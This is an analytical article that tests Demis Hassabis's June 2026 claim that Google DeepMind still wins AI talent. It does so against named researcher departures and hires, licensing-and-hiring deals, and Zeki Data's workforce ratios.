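# Is Google Still Winning AI Talent? Demis Hassabis's June 2026 Claim and the Evidence

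## What Hassabis said at Cannes in June 2026

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. It builds Gemini, Google's family of general AI models, along with models that generate images and video, and research systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is based in London, has research centres in North America and continental Europe, and had about 6,000 employees in 2025. Its closest competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. All three are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability.

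In mid-June 2026, two of Google DeepMind's most famous researchers announced that they were leaving for competitors, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic. A few days later, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave an on-stage interview at Cannes Lions, an advertising festival in the south of France. Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, interviewed him and wrote up his answers as *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent* (2026). Hassabis was more careful than that headline, and he made several separate claims, some of which could be true while others were false.

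### Google DeepMind and the 2023 merger

Hassabis, born in London in 1976, was a child chess prodigy, then a video game designer, then a neuroscientist. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Their goal was to build what researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Google bought the company in 2014. Two years later DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2024 Hassabis and Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker for work on proteins, in their case AlphaFold.

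When Google bought DeepMind, it already had an AI research group called Google Brain, which had started in California in 2011. In 2017 Shazeer and several colleagues at Google published the Transformer, the neural-network design that underlies nearly every large language model today. Google merged the two groups under Hassabis in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, wanted to put "all this talent into one focused team", as Alba and Love (2023) reported for Bloomberg. In a message to staff, which Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day, Hassabis promised more speed and simpler decisions.

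He later gave a more practical reason, telling Fortune's podcast in February 2026 that even Google did not have the computing power for two frontier projects under one roof (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Hassabis ran the merged laboratory until August 2026, when he moved to a new role that Pichai announced in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

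Scarce computing power also helps explain why labs compete so hard for individual researchers. A lab with enough computing power for only a few very large training runs needs people who can tell in advance which ideas are worth including. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists that judgment first among the things that make a star researcher valuable, followed by experience running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit other sought-after scientists. Rivals can read a researcher's papers, but they have to hire the researcher to gain these abilities. Because well-known researchers attract others, one departure can also lead to more.

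Business Insider's *The AI talent wars are heating up again* (2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the technology of Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI, and bring him back. Albergotti compared the leverage of researchers like Shazeer to that of star athletes, and noted that venture capital firms routinely fund start-ups solely because their founders had worked at a lab like DeepMind.

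### The exchange with Albergotti

The interview took place on Tuesday 23 June 2026 on the Google Beach, the company's venue at the festival, according to Marketing Edge's *Cannes Lions 2026* (2026). It is easy to confuse with Hassabis's session the next afternoon in the Palais, the festival's main building, partly because Semafor's video of the Tuesday interview carries Wednesday's date. Bloomberg journalist Francine Lacqua chaired the Wednesday session, which the programme lists as Cannes Lions' *The Future of Creativity with Demis Hassabis* (2026).

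The fullest English record is CEOInterviews.AI's transcript of the video, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* (2026). About two minutes of the 29-minute conversation were about talent. Most of the rest was about AI and creative work, the subject of Albergotti's follow-up article, *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI* (2026).

Albergotti opened by asking whether the path to AGI ran through text-based models such as Anthropic's Mythos or needed models that also handle images, video and sound. Hassabis talked first about the risks of AI and then defended Google's habit of betting on many approaches at once. He said Google had always had the broadest and deepest research bench, and that this was why "maybe 90% or plus" of the big breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry had come from Google Brain or DeepMind. He made this claim, giving the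 Transformer and AlphaGo as examples, before anyone had mentioned talent.

Albergotti then recalled a time when DeepMind and Google together seemed to have almost all the major talent in AI "under one corporate roof". He said at least three frontier competitors now wanted the same people, and asked whether DeepMind still had "the right talent to win the race to AGI". Neither man named Shazeer or Jumper in the exchange.

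Hassabis said that people moved a lot between all the leading labs and that "we win our fair share of the top talent". He claimed that Google had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any leading lab. He also said it was still producing "the absolute frontier work", both in its foundation models (large general models such as Gemini) and in others, such as the video models Omni and Veo, that would eventually feed into them. He called the market "ferociously competitive", probably more so than any the technology industry had seen, and thought this was inevitable because every important company now wanted to be in AI, a field academics had regarded as career suicide when he started DeepMind in 2010.

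Whether that amounts to a yes is debatable. The answer starts with "Yeah", which a Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* ("90% of modern AI's breakthroughs came from us!", 2026), renders as a plain yes. But people often say "yeah" just to start a sentence, and Hassabis went on to describe the size of his staff without returning to the race to AGI or saying that Google had the people to win it.

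The versions in circulation also differ on whether the comparison is with all labs or only the leading ones. In Albergotti's article the bench is the biggest "of any of the labs out there", and Semafor's description of the video, which Video Highlight's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* reproduces, has the same wording. The transcript has "any of the leading labs". It contains errors, such as "more stream ideas" where Marketing Edge has "more extreme ideas", but 凤凰网 also has "leading labs". Whoever translated that version probably did not work from the same English text, since it mentions Google's image model Nano Banana where the English has Imagen. "Leading" is therefore the better reading, and it narrows the claim to a comparison with a handful of rivals.

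Semafor also reversed the order of Hassabis's remarks by putting the big bench first. On stage, he mentioned the fair share first, almost as a concession, then said "but" and turned to the big bench.

### Four claims and what would test them

Hassabis's claim about Google's bench concerns how many researchers the company has at one moment and how many fields they cover. Testing it means applying one definition of a researcher to every leading lab on the same date. This is hard because Google DeepMind's roughly 6,000 employees include people who do no research, while Google also employs AI researchers outside Google DeepMind, and Hassabis did not say whether he was counting them. He also said "by far", so a narrow lead would not be enough to support the claim. Breadth needs a separate measure, such as the number of research fields in which each lab keeps a working team or publishes regularly.

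Hassabis had used the phrase before the departures. In an earlier interview with Big Technology, he spoke of a "deep and rich research bench" to argue that Google could scale up existing methods and look for new ones at the same time. At Cannes, he used it to answer a question about lost talent. A bench in sport is where the substitutes sit, so in that context the word implies that somebody can take over when a leading researcher leaves. Establishing that would take evidence that projects kept their pace after the people who led them left, which a headcount can't provide.

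Hassabis's boast also leaves out a drawback of size, which is that more people compete for chips. Albergotti gives Google's computing power as one of its best recruiting tools, above all its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it designs for training and running AI models. But researchers care about the share of those chips they can actually use. Samira Khan, a Google DeepMind employee whom Business Insider quoted, wrote that the high density of talent at Google leads to "incredible internal competition for resources". She meant it partly as praise, because in her view it also makes the organisation resilient.

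The "fair share" claim is about flow, meaning who joins in a given period, and it is by far the vaguest of the four. Fair could mean an equal split among the frontier labs, a share in proportion to size, or as many people as Google used to get. Suppose four labs compete for 100 outstanding researchers in a year, and Google already employs half of all the researchers at those labs. Hassabis could call it fair if Google hired 25 of the 100, which is an equal split, or 50, which is in proportion to its size.

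The phrase also covers only the people Google hires. If Google hired its 25 and lost 40 of similar quality to the other three labs, he could still truthfully say that it had won its fair share, even though it would have 15 fewer outstanding people. So the useful evidence is the ratio of arrivals to departures, preferably between specific pairs of labs, since a move from Google to Anthropic is better evidence about the competition than a retirement. Top researchers would also need a separate ratio, because a good ratio across thousands of engineers could hide a bad one among the few dozen people every lab wants.

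His claim about "absolute frontier work" concerns output, and there was evidence against it on the day he spoke. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google's best available models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often ranked outside the top five on benchmark leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese labs. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, about four months after its previous large model. Over the same months, Anthropic had released two significant updates to its Opus models and the new Mythos class.

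Leaderboards for text models can test only part of Hassabis's claim, because he was also talking about video, which needs different tests. But he did include foundation models, and for those "absolute" looks hard to defend as of June 2026. Output is also delayed evidence of talent. The models on sale that month were the work of people who had been at Google over the previous year or more, including Shazeer, so any harm his departure did to Gemini would show up only in later models.

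Hassabis had been making versions of the 90% claim for months, and the details varied. The 2023 message to staff said the two groups had laid "much of the foundations" of the AI industry. By February 2026, according to Lichtenberg, the claim was that something like 90% of the industry was built on their technology or discoveries. In April the figure referred to breakthroughs, and Hassabis credited Google Research as well as Google Brain and DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). At Cannes he limited the claim to "the last decade" and added "or plus".

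To check the number, someone would have to list breakthroughs, decide how much each one counts, and assign each to an employer. The Next Web judged the claim broadly consistent with the academic record, but considered the exact proportion a matter of interpretation and thought the claim served as positioning as much as history. That seems right. No one disputes that the Transformer came out of Google, and a list heavy with work from 2013 to 2020 would favour Google strongly, while one that gave more weight to turning language models into products would favour it less.

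Even if the figure is exact, it is weak evidence about talent in 2026. The people who made the breakthroughs can leave, and Shazeer, a co-author of the first example Hassabis gave, had just left. That history might still help Google recruit if young researchers want to work where the famous results came from, but the effect should then appear in the hiring figures.

Hassabis acknowledged the departures and said that Google also gained from people moving. He did not say, in that answer, that Google was "still winning". A company that takes a fair share of a contested market is one of several winners, far short of the near-monopoly that Albergotti had described in the question and Hassabis did not dispute. In February he had gone further and called Google's talent "better than anywhere else in the world by a long way", as Lichtenberg quotes him. At Cannes his superlatives described Google's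 bench, mostly its size and breadth.

### Google's statement and Albergotti's argument

A Google spokesperson told Semafor that the small number of departures would not affect the company's overall trajectory. In a longer statement to Business Insider the same day, the spokesperson said that competition for AI talent was strong and that Google remained confident it could attract and retain people, including from rival labs. The spokesperson added that Google's talent pool included top-level PhDs, researchers and engineers, so a handful of exits would not change its course. Outsiders can check one claim that the statement adds to Hassabis's remarks on stage, which is that Google was hiring from its rivals as well as losing people to them.

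Albergotti went further in defending Google, in a part of his article that he labelled as his own view. He argued that when top researchers leave, the laboratory usually has more of a publicity problem than an operational one. He said the competition that matters is for the best doctoral students, whom technology companies court at universities, and that ten brilliant new graduates are more likely to produce the next breakthrough than one executive who made big discoveries years ago. He also questioned whether Google was behind at all. He argued that Anthropic leads only if text models are the route to AGI, and that Google was betting they are not by working on video, music and biotechnology. On this view, a few exits did not justify the fall in Alphabet's share price the day before the interview.

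Albergotti's argument is partly persuasive. The Transformer and AlphaFold were surprises, and a company that wants more of them has reason to hire widely among people nobody has heard of yet. But he gave no figures for how many of those graduates Google was hiring, and without them his argument doesn't show that Google has an advantage over Anthropic or OpenAI, which recruit at the same universities. His description of an executive living on old discoveries also doesn't fit Shazeer or Jumper well. Shazeer was a vice president of engineering working on Gemini when he resigned. According to Kahn, Jumper had kept building models of how proteins bind to each other and to drug molecules, and had become interested in language models as tools for science.

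The market for graduates is linked to the market for stars. If Axios is right that leading researchers draw others to a lab, some of the ten brilliant graduates will choose an employer because of who already works there. New graduates also lack the experience of very large experiments that makes the stars expensive.

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, published the opposite interpretation on the day of the interview. He had interviewed Jumper many times over four years and did not think money was his main motive. Kahn judged that Jumper would have left only if he thought Anthropic offered a better scientific opportunity, which would be much worse news for Google than being outbid. This is one journalist's inference, and Jumper had not publicly explained his decision. But a researcher in Jumper's position knows a good deal about the prospects of the laboratory he is leaving, which the publicity argument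 does not take into account. Even Khan, who had vouched for Google's resilience, added the qualification that "there is just one Noam Shazeer".

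## Named researchers who left Google and who joined it

Noam Shazeer has joined and left Google twice. He first joined in 2000 (Dey and Cai, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026). In 2017, he and his co-authors published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer. Older language networks mostly processed sentences one word at a time. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. This made it practical to train much larger models on much more text.

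### Shazeer, Character.AI and the $2.7 billion deal

Shazeer then helped build LaMDA, Google's first chatbot based on a large language model. His colleague Daniel De Freitas led that project and an earlier one called Meena, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Google would not release the chatbot, and both men left in 2021. Kahn reports that Shazeer is believed to have written an anonymous memo, later leaked, that described Google as too bureaucratic, slow and risk-averse to beat smaller rivals. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year after he left.

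The two men founded Character.AI, whose users chat with simulated versions of real people and fictional characters. It raised $193 million and reached a valuation of $1 billion, but by 2024 it was struggling, as Kruppa and Thomas reported in *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit* (2024) for the Wall Street Journal. In August 2024, Google made a licensing-and-hiring deal with Character.AI, paying to license its technology and hiring its leading people without buying the company.

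Potter Anderson (2024), a law firm that advised Google, wrote that Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language models and that both founders returned to Google with some of their researchers. Character.AI kept its chatbots but stopped developing its own models and turned to open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Its investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the last funding round. The deal price implies a value of roughly $2.5 billion for the whole company, close to the $2.7 billion that the Wall Street Journal reported, so for shareholders the deal was much like a sale.

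Google was officially paying for the licence, but the Wall Street Journal found that the main purpose was to get Shazeer back, according to Shibu's *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee* (2024). Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin played a key part in his return, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. Brin had said at a conference that Google had been too timid about releasing AI applications, which was more or less Shazeer's old complaint.

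The $2.7 billion paid for the licence and the other researchers as well as for one man, so the many accounts that treat it as his price alone exaggerate what Google lost when he left again. De Freitas was still a research scientist at Google DeepMind in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Google made Shazeer co-lead of Gemini, and Dey and Cai describe him as a key figure in closing the gap with ChatGPT. On 17 June 2026, 22 months after the deal, Shazeer announced on X that he was leaving for OpenAI. Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) quotes part of the post, in which he called the decision difficult and said he was proud of the team at Google. He gave no reason for leaving. Google told Reuters it was grateful for his contributions.

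Shazeer's job at OpenAI is to lead research on architecture, the basic design of the models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with from the start. Neither company disclosed the terms.

The Next Web's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* concluded that money buys "presence but not permanence". That seems fair, but Google still got almost two years of Shazeer's work, during which Gemini caught up a good deal. Kahn presumes that any period the deal required him to stay had ended, in which case Google had to compete for him again. It could offer him a senior job and a great deal of money, but he chose OpenAI. Of the individual cases, this is probably the worst for Hassabis's claim, because Google had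 already shown how much it wanted Shazeer.

### Jumper, Adler and Pritzel move to Anthropic

John Jumper announced his departure on Friday 19 June, as Singh reported in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, says this was one day after Shazeer's announcement, while Axios says it was two. Reuters dates Shazeer's post to Wednesday, but the copy that Neowin reproduces is dated Thursday, probably because of time zones.

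Jumper had been at DeepMind for nearly nine years and was a vice president and engineering fellow. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures that would otherwise have required slow laboratory experiments. Hassabis replied publicly to Jumper's post, writing that what they had achieved with AlphaFold had "changed the world", according to Singh.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently told Bloomberg that the company planned to do more in biology, and Kahn has no doubt that hiring Jumper was part of this. Kahn also senses that science matters less at Google DeepMind than it did just before ChatGPT. But Google still has a large team applying AI to science and had recently built a Gemini-based system to help researchers in many fields, so Jumper could have stayed and worked on AI for science there.

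On 24 June, the day after Hassabis's interview with Albergotti, Bloomberg reported that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel were also planning to join Anthropic. Both had worked on AlphaFold, but by 2026 they were working on Gemini. Adler was on Google's AI coding effort, according to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026). Pritzel worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, according to McCann's *Google Talent Moves to Anthropic, Raising Prospect of Scientific AI Push* (2026).

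Coding and pretraining are central to the competition between Gemini and Claude, so these two exits may have helped Anthropic's main product more directly than Jumper's did, although hardly anyone outside the field had heard of either man. McCann's headline instead connects the moves with science. The exits also fit Axios' observation that one prominent departure can lead to others, since both men followed a former colleague to the same company within days. It is not publicly known whether Jumper recruited them.

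On the day Hassabis made his "fair share" claim, two famous researchers were known to have left Google. A day later the count was four well-regarded researchers, three of whom had gone to Anthropic. The Next Web wrongly called Adler and Pritzel the second pair to leave for Anthropic within a week; Shazeer, one of the first two, had gone to OpenAI. Small errors like this are easy to make when news comes quickly, and they make the departures look a little worse than they are.

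### Researchers who left to start companies

Google has also lost people who founded their own companies instead of joining existing competitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024 to found Reflection AI. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo with David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, who spent nearly 13 years there.

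Silver's departure became public on 30 January 2026, when Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had founded a laboratory called Ineffable Intelligence. Silver is an authority on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring a reward. AlphaGo learned much of its game this way, by playing against itself. Silver's company is betting that reinforcement learning is the way to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. This scientific goal is the closest thing to a stated reason for his departure.

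Investors had long pursued Silver. Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture capital firm Flying Fish, approached him in early 2024 in case he ever decided to leave and start a company, and her firm made the first investment in Ineffable. In April 2026 Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first substantial funding). *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports these details, as well as a computing partnership that Ineffable agreed with Google Cloud in July. Google therefore earns some revenue from Silver's company but does not get his research.

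Gorham was one of the six "cofounders" whom Ineffable had added by early September, and four of the others had worked with Silver at DeepMind:

- Junhyuk Oh, who led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, and later used AI to discover new learning algorithms
- Wojciech Czarnecki, who studied how several AI agents learn to cooperate or compete
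- Lasse Espeholt, who helped to build Google's MetNet weather models
- Chris Apps, who managed large research projects

Kahn presents Ineffable's hires as adding to the wave of people leaving Google DeepMind for rival AI companies. But eleven days earlier, Nolan had listed Czarnecki and Espeholt among researchers who had already left, and identified Czarnecki as chief technology officer of another company, Fundamental. Adding the four names to the list of September departures would put at least those two in the wrong month and probably count them twice. The hires are better evidence that former DeepMind colleagues like working together again, which makes it easier for the next founder to leave.

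The departures of 5 August 2026 involved even more senior people. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, left to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* identifies them as Sanjay Ghemawat, a senior fellow at Google; Oriol Vinyals, a vice president at DeepMind; and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. Dean and Ghemawat had been at Google the longest and had worked on its early search infrastructure, which let thousands of ordinary computers work as one.

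Discovery Loop aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, a business that may make profits but must also pursue a stated public purpose. Dean was one of the few people discussed here who gave a reason for moving. He told the New York Times that outside a public company, the founders could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. This is a fairly mild criticism of Google, since it would also rule out any other listed company, including Microsoft and Meta.

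Google gave up less here than it did with Shazeer, because Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and supplies its cloud computing. Sundar Pichai told staff, in a message Google published, that the two companies will also collaborate on a research framework for machine-learning systems and the infrastructure they need. Alphabet's shares in the start-up will gain value if it succeeds, and Google may learn something useful from the collaboration.

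None of this replaces the daily work four people did on Google's own models. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes a since-deleted post by Peter J. Liu, a former Google employee, who wrote that "The Gemini leadership left" and that Shazeer had gone earlier. Liu was reacting within hours and overstated the case, because Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of Gemini that day, had been at DeepMind for 13 years. But Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had shared the technical leadership of Gemini, and Google lost all three in seven weeks. Hassabis's move to a new role came the same afternoon, and a Google spokesperson told Axios that it was unrelated to Dean's exit.

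### Who joined Google

Fewer named researchers joined Google than left it, and most of those who joined are less well known. Google's biggest hiring success of 2025 came through another licensing-and-hiring deal, with Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI tool for programmers. After OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion collapsed in July 2025, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its technology and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff to work on coding at Google DeepMind. Google took no stake in Windsurf, and another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of the company a few days later.

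Windsurf is the clearest case of Google beating OpenAI to a group of people. It also shows that Google can get talent through deals few other employers can afford. Google spent a reported $5.1 billion in a year on the Windsurf and Character.AI deals, hiring each start-up's leaders without buying the company. Still, Google lost its best-known recruit from Character.AI within two years. Mohan and Chen will reach the two-year mark in July 2027.

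At the end of 2025, a Google spokesperson said that the company had hired more people from competitors than in 2024 and that former employees had remained a steady share of its hires, according to The Hans India's *Google Turns to Its Alumni to Regain AI Edge Amid Talent War*. Outsiders cannot check the claim about competitors without names or totals. The article's main example of a prominent employee who had returned was Shazeer, who resigned about six months later.

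Returning staff are ambiguous evidence that Google is winning AI talent. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in early 2023, as TechRadar's *Quite a few of the AI software engineers hired by Google* notes, so it has a large pool of former employees to hire from. Someone who comes back from Anthropic has compared two frontier labs and picked Google, but someone Google laid off and later rehired may not have had that choice.

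Yi Tay is one of a few returning researchers who have given their reasons. He left to join the founding team of Reka, a start-up that trained its own language models, and explained his return in a personal essay, *Returning to Google DeepMind*. He described learning to cope with unreliable chips and suppliers at Reka, and valued what he had learned about building a company, but he returned because he still thought of himself as a scientist more than anything else. His account supports Google's case quite well, since a researcher who mainly wants to run experiments may prefer a company that already has working computers.

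Jacob Devlin similarly left Google for OpenAI in 2023 and soon returned, as Victor and Efrati reported in *AI Boomerang*. His return shows that researchers were already moving in both directions between the two companies by 2023, but it is weak evidence about 2026.

Google DeepMind also recruited Jasjeet Sekhon as chief strategy officer. Sekhon had been chief scientist at Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm, and a professor at Harvard and Yale, according to CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*. He said AGI would be an unprecedented technology and that he wanted to guide it responsibly. He came from outside the leading AI labs and was hired for a strategy job, so his move is weak evidence of whether Google can attract the researchers OpenAI and Anthropic want.

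Barret Zoph, the best-known research hire of the summer, announced on 26 August 2026 that he was joining Google DeepMind as vice president of research, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*. Zoph spent six years at Google Brain, where he worked on neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks. He then became a vice president of research at OpenAI. In 2024 he left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

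Thinking Machines dismissed him in January 2026, for reasons he disputes, and he went back to OpenAI to run enterprise sales. By late June he had left again. He has led research at OpenAI, but Google did not hire him from a research post there, and he had been gone for about two months when he announced the move. Very few people have his experience, so it's reasonable to count him as a gain, but he does not offset the loss of Shazeer, who left a job at the top of Gemini for one at Google's main competitor.

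Google has been able to rehire people throughout the period, usually when their start-ups ran into trouble or they had tired of running one. The Next Web took Zoph's arrival as a sign that Google could still attract people back, and thought this had not been obvious two years earlier, when nearly all the moves were away from Google. That gets the history wrong, because two years earlier, almost to the month, Google had just brought back Shazeer, De Freitas and part of their team. It is harder to persuade researchers to leave OpenAI or Anthropic while those companies are doing well, and by early September 2026 Google had no publicised hires of this kind comparable to its losses in June.

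### How far lists of names can be trusted

The search company Keenable tried to list all researchers who moved directly between frontier labs, using software to scan 2,708 search results. *June's Google DeepMind exodus caps 23 researcher moves between frontier labs* (2026) reports at least 23 such moves between 1 January and 9 September, though Keenable warns that its automated method can make mistakes. The count excludes new companies such as Discovery Loop and Ineffable, so it omits Dean and Silver. It includes Zoph as moving from OpenAI to Google DeepMind, even though he had already left OpenAI.

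Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, counted 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten AI companies in August 2026, according to Nolan. The 23 reported moves amount to only about one for every 900 of those people, though Zeki's ten companies are not exactly the ones involved in the moves. Hundreds or thousands of other people presumably changed jobs without press coverage. Axios reports that several Google employees said publicly that they had resigned over the company's April agreement with the Pentagon, but it does not name them.

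Because the press mostly covers famous researchers, a list of named moves also makes Google's record look worse than it is. Hardly any newspaper would have reported Jumper's arrival at DeepMind in 2017, when he was a little-known scientist, but his departure after winning a Nobel Prize was news around the world. A lab that hires people before they become famous gets far more coverage when they leave than when they join. Google could hire two people for each one who left and still have headlines almost entirely about departures. A little-known researcher who joined Google in 2026 may be as prominent as Jumper by 2035, and a list of names cannot test that part of Albergotti's argument about young recruits.

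This bias affects direct moves between labs less, because journalists have as much reason to report a star leaving OpenAI for Google as the reverse. In June 2026, four prominent people left Google for OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody of similar reputation moved the other way. Selective reporting alone is unlikely to explain that imbalance, but it is partly due to Google's size. Google had been hiring well-known researchers for over a decade before Anthropic existed, so it had more of them, and more would leave Google than Anthropic even if researchers changed labs at random.

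Hassabis's other defence was that people move between all the leading labs, and there are many examples. OpenAI rehired two co-founders of Thinking Machines, Zoph and Luke Metz, in January 2026, and another researcher, Lia Guy, was on her way there within days, as Fortune (2026) reported. In late July Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, and she was reportedly returning to OpenAI (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). Meta hired researchers for its superintelligence group at great expense and soon lost several of them. In 2025 it also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI lost its product chief, the head of its video project Sora and a chief technology officer for business customers on a single day in 2026.

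These cases make Google's losses look more ordinary, but some aren't closely comparable. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence are young companies without Google's money or chips, and two of the three people who left OpenAI that day ran products or business technology. Anthropic is also missing from the examples. It gained three of the four researchers who left Google in June, and Axios' article about labs that struggle to keep people names nobody who had left Anthropic. High turnover across the industry is a good answer to the suggestion that Google is uniquely troubled, but a weaker one to questions about Anthropic.

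The distinction between losing people to a rival and losing them to a partner is blurry. Google is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it profits a little from Anthropic's success, as it would from Discovery Loop's. The difference is that Claude competes with Gemini for customers. Pritzel's move from training Gemini to training Claude therefore helps a competitor as well as depriving Google of his work. Google also loses Dean's help with Gemini, but his departure doesn't benefit Claude or ChatGPT, at least for now.

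A list of researchers fixed before anyone left is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on which exits reporters noticed. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, the version that made the system famous, had 29 named authors. Nolan reports that Zeki found 13 of them had left DeepMind by August 2026. That is 45% over five years, or about 11% of the remaining group each year at a steady rate. Thinking Machines lost roughly a third of its founding team in about 18 months, or around 24% a year. Keeping people longer than a struggling start-up is a low standard, and the AlphaFold2 authors are unusually attractive to other employers, so neither figure can represent a whole company.

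The AlphaFold2 group changed through reassignments as well as resignations. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year, some to Gemini and others to work such as enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion, or to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. DeepMind had already split up much of the Nobel-winning team by the time Jumper's departure made the news.

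## Workforce data on hires and exits

Hassabis's remark about a fair share of top talent covered far more people than the few dozen whose moves made the news. Zeki Data's August 2026 analysis is the best public evidence on the others. Zeki used public information to work out how many research and advanced-engineering staff each of the ten companies it studied was hiring and losing, where the leavers went and what they specialised in.

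Tom Hurd, a former head of intelligence analysis in the British government, founded Zeki with Margaux Bergen in 2021. The company supplies governments and companies with information about where skilled people work and why they move, according to a press release from Zeki Research, then the company's name. Zeki gave the new analysis exclusively to Fortune, where Nolan reported it, and does not seem to have published it elsewhere. Outsiders therefore have Zeki's percentages and ratios but not the headcounts behind them. Google DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

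### Zeki's ratios and the people they cover

Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people hired in a period divided by the number who left. At Google DeepMind, it fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. For 2025, Zeki reported ratios of 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind was still hiring about two researchers for each one it lost. The "losing its grip" headline on Nolan's article refers to how that ratio had changed and how it compared with rivals' ratios. Both matter, but the comparison sets one quarter of 2026 at Google DeepMind against the whole of 2025 elsewhere. The difference in periods hardly matters for Anthropic, whose ratio was eleven times as high as Google DeepMind's. It could matter for Meta, whose ratio was 3 to 1, because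 a general slowdown in hiring during 2026 might account for a gap that small.

Zeki Data had no obvious bias against Google. Its *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) predicted that "Google's talent concentration will set the stage of LLM [large language model] dominance". Fourteen months later, Google's best models trailed on many leaderboards, which is a reason not to treat counts of talented people as forecasts of results.

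The analysis includes research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff". It leaves out managers, executives, interns and people in customer-facing or non-technical jobs. Shazeer and Jumper, whose departures prompted the question at Cannes, were both vice presidents, so they may not be in the data. OpenAI and Anthropic give the title "member of technical staff" to many of their engineers, whatever they work on, so Zeki may be counting a wider range of people at those labs than at Google DeepMind. Zeki also acknowledges that its totals may be too low because it relies on public information.

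### How growth raises the ratio

A lab's ratio of hires to exits depends on how fast the lab is growing as well as on the share of its researchers who leave. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them. If one lab grows by 10%, it hires 200 people and its ratio is 2 to 1. If the other grows by 150%, it hires 1,600 people and its ratio is 16 to 1, even though researchers were equally likely to leave either lab. In general, the ratio equals 1 + g/d, where g is the yearly growth rate and d is the share of staff who leave in a year.

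Since 2022, according to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year at Google DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. It is much easier to grow that fast from a small base. The Information reported that Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI went from 375 in February to 770. Adding 215 people more than tripled Anthropic's size, but it would have increased a company of 6,000, Google DeepMind's approximate size in 2025, by less than 4%.

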